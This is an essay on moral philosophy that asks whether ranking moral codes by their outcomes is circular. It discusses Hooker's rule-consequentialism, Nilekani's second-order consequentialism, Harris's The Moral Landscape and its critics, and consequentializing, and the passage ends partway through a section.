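# The circularity of ranking moral codes by the outcomes they produce

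## Choosing a moral code by the outcome it produces

A moral code is a set of principles that people can live by, such as keeping promises, not stealing, and looking after your own children before other people's. Codes conflict, and moral philosophers have long argued about how to choose between them. One proposal is to choose the code that would lead to the best world if people adopted it. George Berkeley put forward a version of this in 1712, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) names him as arguably the first rule consequentialist. On Berkeley's account, we should choose rules for the good of mankind and then act according to those rules.

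Choosing the moral code that produces the best outcome seems circular. An outcome can only be best according to some ranking of outcomes, and such a ranking looks like a moral standard fixed before the choice began. The procedure would then use one moral standard to choose among moral standards.

### The scheme in three steps

The procedure, or selection scheme, goes like this:

1. List the candidate codes, meaning the codes under comparison.
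2. For each candidate, predict the outcome of adopting it.
3. Pick the candidate whose outcome ranks highest.

As a formula, with $C$ for the set of candidates:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} R(f(c))$$

Here $f$ takes a moral code and returns its outcome, which is the whole state of the world that would follow if people adopted the code. That state includes the resources spent teaching the code and the damage people do when they fall short of it. The outcome ranking $R$ orders outcomes from better to worse by giving each a score, and "arg max" means the code whose outcome scores highest.

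In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, the economist John Harsanyi (1985) set up moral choice in much this way, treating every moral decision as a problem of maximising social utility under constraints. He added that for someone who judges rules rather than single acts, the alternatives are, on close analysis, comprehensive moral codes. Harsanyi had therefore already specified $R$, which the formula leaves unspecified.

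A moral code differs from a ranking of outcomes, though the same person may hold both. A code specifies what people must, may or must not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains that a morality, in the descriptive sense, is a code of conduct that a group endorses or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. A ranking only places some states of the world above others, without requiring any action. Someone could accept a short list of prohibitions and have no opinion about whether a richer world with less leisure is better than a poorer one with more. Philosophers mark the same difference with the words "right" and "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) reports a common mid-twentieth-century view that the main business of moral theory is to understand those two notions and how they connect. The selection scheme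 connects them by using a ranking of outcomes to choose the code, which then specifies how people are to act.

### Facts in one function, values in the other

If a society taught its children never to lie, even to spare someone's feelings, strangers might trust one another more and families might quarrel more. Whether these things would happen are hard but factual questions that concern $f$, and evidence bears on them. The circularity problem concerns $R$, which covers whether a world with more trust and more quarrels is better than one with less trust and fewer quarrels. Even a perfect forecast of both worlds would not settle that question.

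Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, lists four things that people may not know when they try to choose by consequences: what their alternatives are, what each might lead to, how likely each result is, and how much value each result has. The first concerns the list of candidates, the second and third concern $f$, and the fourth concerns $R$. Hooker, a defender of rule-consequentialism, nevertheless discusses the fourth as one more piece of information that takes time and effort to obtain. That is reasonable once people have agreed on a standard, since they may still have trouble applying it to a complicated case, but it does not cover the choice of the standard itself.

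Since nobody can forecast a single future for a society, $f$ will in practice return several possible outcomes with a probability for each. The usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the products. In Hooker's example, an act with a 40% chance of a result worth +5 and a 60% chance of a result worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The same arithmetic works for codes, but $R$ must now measure how much better one outcome is than another, because a bare ordering (this world first, that one second) provides no values to multiply.

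Two examples show the functions at work separately. In the first, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard of value stays fixed and the forecast changes. Code A is simple and undemanding, and has an expected value of *n* once people accept it. Code B is more complicated and demanding, and has an expected value of *n* + 5. B ranks higher on these values alone. But getting a new generation to absorb each code subtracts 1 from A and 7 from B, which leaves *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so A ranks higher. People who disagreed about A and B for this reason could hope to settle the matter by studying how children learn.

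In the second example, the forecasts stay the same but the standard changes. Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* imagines a society with a group of 10,000 people and a group of 100,000. Under one code, each member of the small group gets 1 unit of well-being and each member of the large group gets 10. Under a second code, they get 8 and 9. A plain sum favours the first code, by 1,010,000 to 980,000. If the well-being of the worst off counts double, the second code wins by 1,060,000 to 1,020,000. Both calculations assume the same distribution under each code, so further study of the two societies would not help decide between the codes. Hooker regards the choice between the two ways of counting as unresolved.

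### Why the scheme attracts people

Arguments about principles tend to stall. One person thinks that property rights come first, another that need does, and each ends up repeating an intuition that the other lacks. If they choose a code by its outcome, they can stop asking whose principle is correct and ask what life would be like under each, which history and social science can help answer. This method also looks fair, because every code faces the same test.

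The American philosopher John Dewey had a similar hope for ethics in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he gave up the search for a supreme principle and looked for a method of improving value judgements, which was to live by them and see whether the results were satisfactory. The method is appealing and close to how people revise their ideas about diet or farming, but it depends on what counts as satisfactory. A landlord and a tenant can live through the same reform, agree on everything that happened, and still disagree about whether it went well.

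In many everyday cases the choice of ranking makes no difference, which adds to the appeal of choosing a moral code by its outcomes. Consequentialists, who judge by results, disagree about what well-being consists of and whether its distribution matters. Yet Hooker reports that virtually all of them think the best procedure for making moral decisions would consist largely of common-sense rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that outcomes alone can settle the choice, because nearly all of these theorists give well-being a central place in their rankings. A ranking that put purity or obedience first might well lead to different rules.

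The scheme also shows only that the winning code is good to adopt, by the ranking in use. People were arguing about which code is true, and that needs a separate argument. As *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* points out, the moral theory that would do the most good if people accepted it might not be the correct one.

### Adopting a code is more than complying with it

Early rule-consequentialists asked what would happen if people complied with a set of rules. Most of their successors ask what would happen if people accepted the rules or were taught them. This change determines what goes into $f$.

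In *Second order consequentialism*, Nilekani (2022) defends adopting whichever moral principles it would be best to adopt. He observes that humans, unlike robots, cannot simply insert a new line of code. To adopt a moral code, in his sense, is to commit to deciding by it, even when breaking it would do more good. To internalise it is to train one's dispositions so that one acts on it under pressure, and feels guilt at one's own lapses and resentment at other people's.

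People who have internalised a code will still break it sometimes, and the more demanding the code is, the more often they will. As a crude correction, Nilekani suggests multiplying the code's value at full compliance by the expected rate of compliance. Suppose a saintly code is worth 100 with 40% compliance, and a modest code is worth 60 with 90% compliance. The saintly code scores 40 and the modest code scores 54. Nilekani expects the real calculation to be messier, since some codes do good when nearly everyone follows them and harm when only some people do. Ordinary moral thinking allows for the same point. A person might be glad for others to succeed in following her code and still not want them to try, because she can foresee how they would fail.

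Accepting a code also has effects that don't come from anyone's actions. Suppose that the only way to get people to maximise the general good on every occasion is to make them care about everyone equally, and that they can do this only by caring about everyone weakly. Compliance would be perfect, but people would be apathetic. Hooker uses this case to argue that we should count the consequences of people internalising a code, not just those of their complying with it.

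Perfect compliance is a bad assumption for another reason. If everyone obeyed the rules, rules about punishment would bring almost no benefit and would still take effort to teach, so the code with the best outcome would leave them out, even though any real society needs them. Some theorists therefore assume that an overwhelming majority, perhaps 90% of people, accepts the code. The philosopher Holly Smith pointed out that the result then depends on what the other 10% believe, since a minority with a slightly different code causes far less trouble than one opposed to the majority's code. Others ask what would happen if the code were taught to everyone, without assuming how many would accept it.

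Facts and values are not fully separate here, because someone has to decide which burdens of getting a code adopted count. If a society has brought its members up to believe that women should be subservient to men, persuading them otherwise will take a lot of effort, and a complete forecast would include that effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism argues for leaving it out and imagining instead that each code is taught to children who have not yet learned any morality. Its main reason is that unjustified rules should not affect the assessment merely because people already accept them. Leaving the effort out may be right, but it is a moral decision about what $f$ should measure.

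### Three codes and three worlds

The example used from here on is invented and has three candidate codes. Liberty requires above all that people not coerce one another. Welfare requires them to do whatever makes lives go best overall, and Equality requires them to narrow the gaps between the better and the worse off. Adopting each code leads to a different world, named after that code. Suppose everyone accepts these forecasts, so $f$ is settled.

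Suppose also that each code includes a way to score worlds, though real codes often lack one, as the short list of prohibitions did. Each row of the table gives one code's scores for all three worlds.

| Scores given by | Liberty world | Welfare world | Equality world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| Welfare | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Equality | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To run the scheme, someone has to choose a row to serve as $R$. Liberty's row selects Liberty, whose world scores highest at 30, and Equality's row selects Equality, whose world scores highest at 10. Welfare's row also selects Equality, because it gives the Equality world 6 and the Welfare world 5.

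People who try to work out what is best for everyone, case by case, make mistakes and tend to favour themselves, and others trust them less as a result. A society with a simpler code about equality might avoid some of these problems and end up with slightly more welfare.

The numbers are fictitious, and so far only comparisons within a row mean anything. The rows have no common unit, so Liberty's 30 doesn't necessarily stand for more value than Equality's 10, and adding up a column would be meaningless for now. When the forecasts are certain, only the order of the scores within a row affects the choice. If Liberty's scores for the worlds were 3, 2 and 1, choosing by them would still select Liberty.

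With the candidates and forecasts fixed, the winner depends on $R$. Nilekani defends the scheme at length without saying where $R$ comes from, describing himself as "silent about my theory of the good". But anyone who wants to use the scheme needs a source for $R$, and there are roughly four. The first is an openly stated theory of the good, such as the view that an outcome is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. The second is the candidate codes themselves, each judging the worlds by its own row. The third is some combination of the rows, which would need a rule for combining them. The fourth is people's preferences, either the ones they have now or the ones they would have after living under a code.

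## The argument that such a choice is circular

The suspicion of circularity applies to all four sources for the outcome ranking. The argument behind it has five premises:

1. Choosing a code by its outcome requires an outcome ranking.
2. A ranking fit to decide how people should live is itself a moral standard.
3. The ranking belongs to one of the candidate codes, combines the rankings of several, or comes from outside them all.
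4. If it belongs to a candidate, that candidate's supporters are judging its rivals by their own standard. If it is a combination, the rule for combining needs a justification. If it comes from outside, nobody has tested it.
5. Testing it by the same scheme would need another ranking, and premises 2 to 4 apply to that one too.

On this argument, the scheme cannot choose between value systems unless people have already settled on one. The master code is whichever standard supplies the ranking and so decides between the candidates without being tested itself. It may be one of the candidates or a theory that is not on the list.

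Ranking outcomes by people's preferences doesn't get around premise 3. It relies on the view that an outcome is better the more it gives people what they want, and on some way of weighing one person's wants against another's, both of which come from outside the candidate codes.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. People could choose a code by lot, but then its outcome would play no part in the choice. They could accept any code whose outcome is good enough, but "good enough" already sorts outcomes into two ranks. They can avoid picking a ranking only if every available ranking puts the same world first. In the three-code example, the Equality world comes first in the Welfare and Equality rows but last in the Liberty row.

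### Four faults that go by one name

People who call the scheme circular may have any of four complaints in mind, and each has a different remedy.

An argument is circular when it relies on its own conclusion. Suppose a defender of Liberty says that it is the right code because it leads to the best world. When asked why that world is best, she says it is the one where people live by the right code. Each claim rests on the other, so her argument gives a listener who doubts both no reason to believe either.

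In a regress, each reason needs another, without end and without returning to the first. She might say that the Liberty world is best because it contains the least coercion, and that ranking worlds by coercion is right because societies that do so turn out better. Someone will then ask what "better" means. If she answers with a second ranking, they can ask what makes that one right, and so on.

An argument begs the question when it relies on something the other side disputes. Suppose an egalitarian tells a libertarian that Equality is the better code because its world has the smallest gaps between rich and poor. This begs the question because they disagree about whether small gaps matter so much. The argument contains no loop, though, since either of them could measure the gaps. It would be a good argument to give a fellow egalitarian who wasn't sure which code narrows the gaps most.

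The remaining fault is an unstated assumption. If a ministry reports that one moral code is better than another because it would raise average income by a tenth, it assumes without saying so that the extra income matters more than whatever people would give up for it. That assumption may be true, and everyone may accept it. Stating it would let people object to it but would not justify it.

The ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus distinguished some of these in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. His list of arguments for suspending judgement has separate entries for regress, circular reasoning and "hypothesis", which means starting from something that one asks others to grant without proof. A hypothesis is stated openly, unlike the ministry's premise, but Sextus did not think that this made it acceptable.

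The five premises do not show that the scheme is strictly circular. It would be circular only if someone treated a code's victory as evidence for the ranking that produced it, by saying that Equality's ranking must be correct because it belongs to the winning code. A master code need not even select itself, since Welfare's ranking selects Equality. Equality's ranking does select Equality, but this depends on the forecasts. If they had given the Equality world the widest gaps, the same ranking would have selected a different code.

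The regress in premise 5 is a problem only for those who insist that every ranking must pass the scheme's own test. Others can stop at a ranking the scheme has not tested, and may be able to defend it another way.

The scheme begs the question against any party that rejects the ranking it uses. This is true even though Welfare's ranking does not select Welfare, because Liberty's supporters still don't accept that ranking. They would have to live in a world that they score at 0 instead of one that they score at 30, and nobody has given them a reason to score the worlds differently.

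Anyone who presents the scheme as neutral without saying which ranking it uses is relying on an unstated assumption. Harsanyi did not make this mistake, because he openly ranked moral codes by social utility.

In every case, the argument proves that ranking moral codes by their outcomes requires a standard that the ranking cannot supply. This is a weaker charge than circularity, but it still means that people cannot stop arguing about values and argue only about facts.

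### The problem of the criterion

Sextus found the same dependence in disputes about what we know, in passages that Sankey (2011) brings together in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*. When two observers perceive the same thing differently, neither can settle the matter, because each is "party to the disagreement". They need a criterion to judge by. But philosophers also disagree about criteria, and they cannot resolve that dispute without an accepted criterion, which they cannot have until the dispute is resolved. Sextus would not let them assume a criterion, and if they judged it by a further one, he would ask them to justify that one too.

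The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the puzzle in the twentieth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* gives its most general form as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell which are true? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. In Michael DePaul's moral version, the questions are which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. For moral codes, they would be which codes are good and how to tell a good code from a bad one.

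Chisholm thought there were only three ways to respond. A "methodist" assumes a criterion and uses it to sort the cases. A "particularist" starts from cases she is sure about and works out a criterion from them. A sceptic says that neither can begin. The selection scheme is a form of methodism, since it fixes the ranking first and then uses it to sort the codes. A particularist would be surer that slavery is wrong than that any way of scoring worlds is right, and would reject a ranking that selected a code that allowed slavery.

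According to Chisholm, all three responses beg the question against the other two. Even the sceptic assumes that neither question has an answer independent of the other. Chisholm preferred particularism, and objected that the methodist's criterion is both far-reaching and arbitrary. That is a fair worry about outcome rankings, since a one-line formula about pleasure and pain would, through the ranking, determine a society's rules on marriage, property and punishment. But Chisholm said little in defence of particularism beyond remarking that we do know many things. The philosopher Robert Amico objected that this gives no independent reason to prefer particularism.

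Sankey traces the same puzzle through the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper held that arguments can persuade only people who have already decided to accept the results of argument, a decision he called an "irrational faith in reason". If relying on an untested standard were enough to discredit a method, it would discredit scientific reasoning too. Defenders of the selection scheme can draw some support from this, but scientists who disagree about a theory usually share standards of evidence, while the supporters of Liberty and Equality disagree about the standard itself.

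### Whether a ranking is already a moral standard

Premise 2 looks open to attack, because a ranking is only part of a moral code. Suikkanen, in *Ethical Theories as Methods of Ethics*, divides a consequentialist theory into three parts: a person's options, a ranking of those options by how good their consequences are, and a rule that turns the ranking into verdicts about right and wrong. The same ranking can be combined with different rules, such as one that requires the best option or one that permits any option that is good enough.

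A bare ranking lacks such a rule, but the scheme adds the rule that people should adopt whichever code ranks first. With that rule, the ranking determines what parents teach their children and what people feel guilty about. Even if the ranking alone is not a moral standard, the ranking and the rule together are, which is all premise 2 requires.

A better objection is that the standard might be so minimal that everyone already accepts it. For example, supporters of Liberty, Welfare and Equality can all agree that a world where everyone suffers as much as possible is worse than any other. Since all the candidate codes share this judgement, nobody is judging rivals by a standard that belongs to only one of them, and premise 4 does not apply.

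This standard would rule out a code that led to universal agony, but it cannot rank the three worlds in the example, which are all far better than that. To rank them, people would have to add a claim about how much freedom counts against comfort, or about whether gaps matter in themselves, and whichever claim they added, one of the parties would dispute it.

### Sam Harris and his critics

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), the American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris tried to get from the thin standard to a full comparison of moral systems. The title refers to an imagined terrain whose peaks represent great well-being and whose valleys represent deep suffering. In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) argues that values depend on conscious minds, which can flourish or suffer, and that minds obey the laws of nature. He concludes that there are right and wrong answers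 about values, that science could in principle find them, and that some cultures are mistaken about what matters in life. For instance, he says the Taliban are not leading anyone, including themselves, towards a peak.

Harris's view is close to the selection scheme: moral systems are the candidates, science supplies the forecasts, and well-being determines the ranking. He allows for many peaks of well-being and accepts that two people who want to move society towards different peaks may never resolve their disagreement.

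The philosopher Russell Blackford admired the book but thought its main value, well-being, did not come from science. In *Book review*, Blackford (2010) argued that research can tell us how to increase well-being, but that the claim that we should increase it is not a research finding. He called this claim "a sort of *Grundnorm*", a term from legal theory for the basic norm on which every other rule in a system rests.

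Blackford also described a woman called Alice, who cares more about her own family than about the total well-being of all conscious creatures. If we tell her to maximise the total because that is morally right, and then explain that "morally right" just means "maximises the total", we have told her to maximise the total because doing so will maximise the total. This is circular in the strict sense, though the objection applies to Harris only where he relies on such a definition. Without the definition, Alice can still ask why the total should matter more to her than her family does, and Blackford doubted that Harris could answer her.

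Harris replied that the same complaints would rule out a science of medicine. Science does not prove that health is worth having, the meaning of "health" is loose and keeps changing, and some people reject what doctors tell them, yet nobody concludes that there can be no science of medicine. Science as a whole also presupposes certain values, such as respect for evidence and logical consistency. Harris argued that morality can likewise presuppose that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad and worth avoiding. This view has partial support from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had written that some value judgements are as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice, and that they don't need anything else to make them true.

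The physicist Sean Carroll answered in *Morality, Health, and Science*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, that the health analogy has the same flaw as the argument it is meant to protect. Ryan Born gave a fuller answer in an essay that won a contest run by Harris. In 2013 Harris offered $2,000 for the best refutation of his book in under 1,000 words, and $20,000 if it changed his mind. More than 400 people entered, and Blackford judged the entries. Born's essay appeared in Harris's *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014).

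Born argued that neither comparison works. Scientists can commit themselves to evidence and consistency without deciding in advance which theory will be accepted. But a science of morality that begins by declaring that only well-being has intrinsic value, and that our duty is to maximise it, has settled its most basic results before doing any research. Medicine differs because it would not exist as a subject without health as its aim, whereas people can study morality without assuming that well-being is the highest good, and serious rival theories deny that it is.

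Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, was not persuaded by this argument. He pointed out that logic can't validate itself either, and that standards of evidence shape what scientists find reasonable at every stage. He also doubted that the theories were really rivals. He argued that no one would defend Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, the rule to act only on principles we could will everyone to follow) if obeying it reliably made everyone miserable. He said its defenders "smuggle" its good consequences into the discussion.

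This argument shows that misery counts against a code, perhaps decisively when everyone is miserable, but it doesn't show that misery is the only thing that counts. Few people would defend a code that kept everyone contented by deceiving them from birth, and by the same reasoning, this suggests that honesty matters too.

Harris could reply that a deceived population does not have true well-being. According to the Dublin Review of Books' *Mind And Mystery*, he holds that fairness and the golden rule get their force from contributing to well-being, which "captures all that we can intelligibly value". But the more the word covers, the less it helps us rank moral codes. If well-being includes freedom and fairness in whatever proportions are correct, the supporters of Liberty and Equality will each say that their own world has the most of it.

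The medical analogy fails at about the same point. Doctors can work with a loose idea of health partly because they don't have to decide how much health matters compared with other things. When a patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, her doctors can predict what will happen to her, but they can't learn from medical science whether she is wrong to refuse, which is the kind of question moral codes disagree about.

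Agreement about the worst case doesn't settle how to rank other outcomes. In his judge's report on the contest, Blackford asked whether people who agree that universal agony is very bad could then rank every other situation uncontroversially. Harris answered that the worst possible misery really is worse than the greatest possible happiness, and that we can talk about moral truth between those two poles. We may be able to, but ranking the two extremes doesn't determine the order of everything between them.

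Harris is right that presupposing a standard isn't automatically a defect, and the problem of the criterion supports him. But in defending his view he grants the conclusion of the five-premise argument, since he says plainly that the "oughts" are built into the foundations.

Blackford thought we could criticise moral traditions without any such foundation. Most people want a tradition to reduce suffering, regulate conflict, provide security and leave individuals some freedom to live as they like. Those aims are enough to condemn genital mutilation, for example. He compared this to judging refrigerators, where our criteria are not arbitrary even though no single measure binds everyone. This seems a sensible way to reject bad codes. It works less well for choosing between two decent ones, because people who share these aims may weigh them differently. Blackford accepted that some disagreement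 would remain.

### Codes that forbid acts whatever their results

Unlike the three codes in the example, many real codes have no row of scores. Some forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, so the scheme judges them by a standard that their followers reject. A woman who thinks that lying is always wrong may accept that a few more lies would make the world happier. Evidence that a laxer code leads to a better outcome therefore has no bearing on her reason for not lying.

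Some philosophers think that such codes can have a row after all. To "consequentialize" a code is to restate it as a ranking of outcomes, so that doing whatever has the best outcome gives the same verdicts as the original. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) does this by taking whatever the code treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how the outcome ranks. The outcome includes the act itself as well as what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the Ten Commandments. In the restated version, one outcome outranks another if and only if the agent violates the commandments in the second but not in the first. For an absolute ban on lying, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* suggests, roughly, that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

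The words "her own" create a problem for the selection scheme. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his. According to ordinary morality, he should keep it. But two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so under a ranking that is the same for everyone, he should break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that consequentializers usually get the ordinary verdict by letting rankings vary from person to person. Abe's ranking places the world where he keeps his promise above the world where Bert and Carl keep theirs, but a bystander has no good reason to rank them that way.

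The scheme needs one ranking for a whole society, but it now has one for each person. Combining them would require a combining rule, as premise 4 says. Using the bystander's ranking for everyone would drop the feature that the restatement was supposed to preserve. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends another approach, in which a ranking that is the same for everyone can accommodate such prohibitions if people assess states of the world in the first person. That may work for Abe. It is harder to see how it would help a society choose a code, because the world that results when everyone adopts a code has no single "I" in it.

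One method of producing the restated ranking, the Footian Procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, ranks the outcome of every act that the code permits above the outcome of every available act that it forbids. This ranking is derived from the code, so if the code's supporters used it to show that their code has the best outcome, they would come very close to reasoning in a strict circle.

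Even so, they might not get the result they wanted. Suppose a code forbids all lies, including kind ones, and people raised on it often slip and then lie to hide it. A more relaxed code might lead to fewer lies overall, and a ranking that counted lies would put the relaxed code first. Supporters of the strict code would probably not change their minds, since they believe lying is wrong, which is different from believing the world should contain as few lies as possible.

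W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt, two British moral philosophers of the early twentieth century, raised the related objection that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. If they are right, nobody can use the badness of broken promises to justify the code, because that badness depends on the code. Consequentializers reply that this order is backwards, and that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. Anyone who wants to use a restated ranking in the selection scheme needs that reply to succeed.

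Some codes may be impossible to restate as rankings of outcomes. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) identifies several kinds, including codes that allow for moral dilemmas, in which everything a person could do is wrong. If one of the available outcomes ranks highest, the act leading to it is permissible, so there is no dilemma. Other philosophers have suggested a cyclic ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option ranks below another. That might capture the dilemma, but a selection scheme with such a ranking would have no highest outcome and would never pick a code.

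Brown also warns that if every moral theory could be restated as a version of "maximise the good", that slogan would mean only that an act is right if and only if it is right. Suikkanen finds the same flexibility in contractualism, the family of theories based on principles that people could not reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon's version selects the moral code that faces the weakest objections from people living under it. This resembles the selection scheme, with codes ranked by the strength of the objections to them.

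Which code is chosen depends on what counts as an objection. In Suikkanen's example, someone who believes it is wrong to type a thank-you note need only say that receiving a typed one is a burden serious enough to justify rejecting any code that allows it. If people may object only to unhappiness, and may add their objections together, the chosen code is the one that maximises total happiness.

Suikkanen concludes that these frameworks have no implications for how to act until we fill in the values, which we can do only by relying on moral convictions we already hold. He is content with that. He thinks that moral claims we are certain of, such as that torturing babies for fun is wrong, should shape the theory, and that theories are useful as methods for cases where we don't know what to think.

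## Theories that state how outcomes are ranked

Some philosophers choose moral codes by their outcomes and state how they rank those outcomes. This makes their assumption explicit, but a critic can still ask why their ranking should decide between codes that rank outcomes differently. Hooker's rule-consequentialism is a good test of how much this explicitness helps, because he specifies both the forecast and the ranking in some detail.

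### Hooker's ideal code

Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he defines the ideal code as the set of rules that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it. He measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

On Hooker's account, which Nilekani borrows, people who have internalised a rule feel guilt or resentment when someone breaks it, encourage others to follow it, think well of those who do, and believe that these attitudes are justified.

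The word "everywhere" means that one code applies to every society, which is another reason to imagine people learning it as children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism warns that if the effort of overcoming existing beliefs counted, the ideal code could differ between Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s.

Starting with children raises a problem about their teachers, though. If the teachers have already internalised the ideal code, we need to explain how they learned it. If they haven't, the code will conflict with whatever morality they do have, and that conflict has bad effects too. Hooker lists this among the newer objections to his theory and leaves it open.

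He is also vague about the size of the "overwhelming majority". The encyclopedia entry defends a figure of around 90% as a compromise between universal acceptance and the need for rules about punishment. It concedes that any exact figure is partly arbitrary, since 89% or 91% would work equally well.

The effort needed to teach a moral code keeps the ideal code short and fairly undemanding. Young children care mostly about themselves and a few other people, so it would take enormous effort to train them to give up any benefit whenever a stranger would gain slightly more. Hooker's code does require people to help those in need, even when this means a significant sacrifice. But he adds up each person's sacrifices over time, so someone who has already given a great deal need not give more to the next stranger. The code also includes a rule to break other rules when that is necessary to prevent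 disaster. For example, it requires you to take someone's car without permission if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent an accident.

Hooker compares codes by the value that people could reasonably expect them to produce, which may differ from what actually happens. Suppose a society relaxes its sexual rules so that consenting adults can have more pleasure, and a disease that nobody predicted then spreads. Hooker ties wrongness to blame, and he thinks it would be ridiculous to blame people for not following whichever rules would actually have turned out best. If two codes have equally high expected value, rule-consequentialists usually choose the one closer to conventional morality, on the grounds that social change often has unexpected effects, most of which seem bad.

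### How the ranking counts well-being

These details mostly concern the forecast, $f$. To specify the ranking, $R$, Hooker needs an account of what well-being is and a way of adding it up across people.

Philosophers disagree about what well-being is. The classical utilitarians thought it consisted of pleasure and the absence of pain. Others think people are better off when they get what they want, even if they never find out. Still others think well-being consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Codes can rank differently under these accounts. A code that encouraged comforting lies might do well if only pleasure counted and badly if knowledge counted too.

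Hooker could add up well-being as a plain sum or give extra weight to people who have less. He does not favour equality for its own sake, because making the better off worse off can produce equality without helping anyone. In the earlier example of two groups, one code gave 10,000 people 1 unit each and 100,000 people 10 units each. A code that gave all 110,000 people 1 unit each would be equal, but the total would fall from 1,010,000 to 110,000 and nobody would gain. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared this to making everyone blind so that nobody sees better than anyone else.

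Giving priority to the worst off avoids this problem, because it only adds value when those people gain. With two groups, the ranking is a weighted sum:

$$R = w \times (\text{well-being of the worst off}) + (\text{well-being of everyone else})$$

The alternative code in that example gave the small group 8 units each and the large group 9. It loses under the plain sum, where $w = 1$, and wins when $w = 2$. When $w = 5$, the weight that the encyclopedia entry uses, it wins by 1,300,000 to 1,050,000. The two codes tie when

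$$10{,}000w + 1{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000w + 900{,}000$$

which gives $w = 10/7$, or about 1.43. Two people who agree about every fact, and who both want to give the worst off some priority, will therefore choose different codes if one of them sets $w$ at 1.4 and the other at 1.5.

Real societies have many levels of well-being and would need many weights. The entry considers counting a benefit to the worst off four, ten or twenty times as much as the same benefit to the best off, and finds no non-arbitrary way to choose among them. It also raises the worry that any extra weight conflicts with impartiality, since equal benefits to different people would no longer count equally. Hooker wants a ranking that gives "some priority" to the worst off, but he doesn't specify the weight, which decides close cases.

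### Nilekani's second-order consequentialism

Nilekani's theory is more general than Hooker's. In his terms, people use a first-order theory to decide what to do, and a second-order theory to justify deciding that way. He is a consequentialist at the second order, because he thinks we should adopt and internalise whichever moral principles would have the best long-run consequences if we adopted them.

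These principles don't have to be rules. Doctors learn to feel horror at the idea of killing a healthy patient for his organs, and Nilekani thinks it doesn't help to describe that reaction as following a rule. He also thinks the principles we use with strangers are wrong for friends and spouses, and that small decisions and catastrophes may call for different principles too.

The principles do not have to be consequentialist either. Promises are useful because people can rely on them, and people could not if everyone broke a promise whenever that would do slightly more good. A consequentialist therefore has a reason to adopt the practice of keeping a promise even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, unless keeping it would be disastrous. Someone who has adopted this practice and is asked why she is helping a friend will answer that she promised, without mentioning the benefits of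 promising. Nilekani connects this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who said that a man has "one thought too many" if he rescues his wife only after reflecting that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

The theory has an individual and a collective form. In the individual form, each person adopts the principles that would have the best consequences if she adopted them. In the collective form, everyone adopts the principles that would have the best consequences if everyone adopted them. The two forms can differ on pacifism, which might produce the best world if everybody accepted it but could be disastrous for a few pacifists among aggressive neighbours.

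Nilekani prefers the individual form, partly because it avoids this problem. He still expects it to give most people similar principles, because people in the same circumstances should follow the same principles and human beings are psychologically much alike. Someone who internalises a principle will also judge others by it and encourage them to follow it, so the effects of her adopting it include its effects on them. He accepts that, under his theory, people in some circumstances should judge each act by its consequences.

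Switching between the two forms changes which outcomes are forecast, but not how they are ranked. The three-code example assumes that everyone adopts the chosen code, so it fits the collective form. Nilekani would instead ask what would happen if one particular person adopted Liberty, Welfare or Equality. With either set of forecasts, he would still need a row of scores, and he hasn't chosen one because he doesn't say what is good. Someone following his instruction to adopt the code with the best consequences could therefore end up adopting Liberty or Equality, depending on the row.

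This matters because one of his main arguments for a second-order theory is that it gives a non-arbitrary answer to how much morality can demand of us. Suppose one code asks well-off people to give away a tenth of their income and another asks for half. Even if we could perfectly forecast the outcomes of both codes, we could not choose between them without deciding how much the givers' losses count against the recipients' gains, and whether the givers' freedom to spend their own money also counts.

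Nilekani says in his conclusion that a full version of his theory would need "a developed theory of the Good". He is entitled to defend the theory's structure separately from an account of the good, as many consequentialists do. He also points out that everyone who cares about consequences at all must ask how one world is better than another, and he argues that non-consequentialists have the harder task because they must balance the answer against their other principles. But someone who thinks that promises bind us whatever their effects can decide to keep one without ranking worlds, while Nilekani needs a ranking before he can say whether to adopt the practice of promising.

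### What the ranking may contain

Anyone who fills in the ranking faces a dilemma over whether to include moral ideas such as justice, desert and rights.

Suppose the ranking includes desert and rights, so that a world is better when people get what they deserve and respect one another's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that "What a theory simply presupposes, it does not explain." People turn to moral theory partly to learn what rights they have and why rights matter. Choosing a code by its outcome cannot answer those questions if the ranking already assumes the answers.

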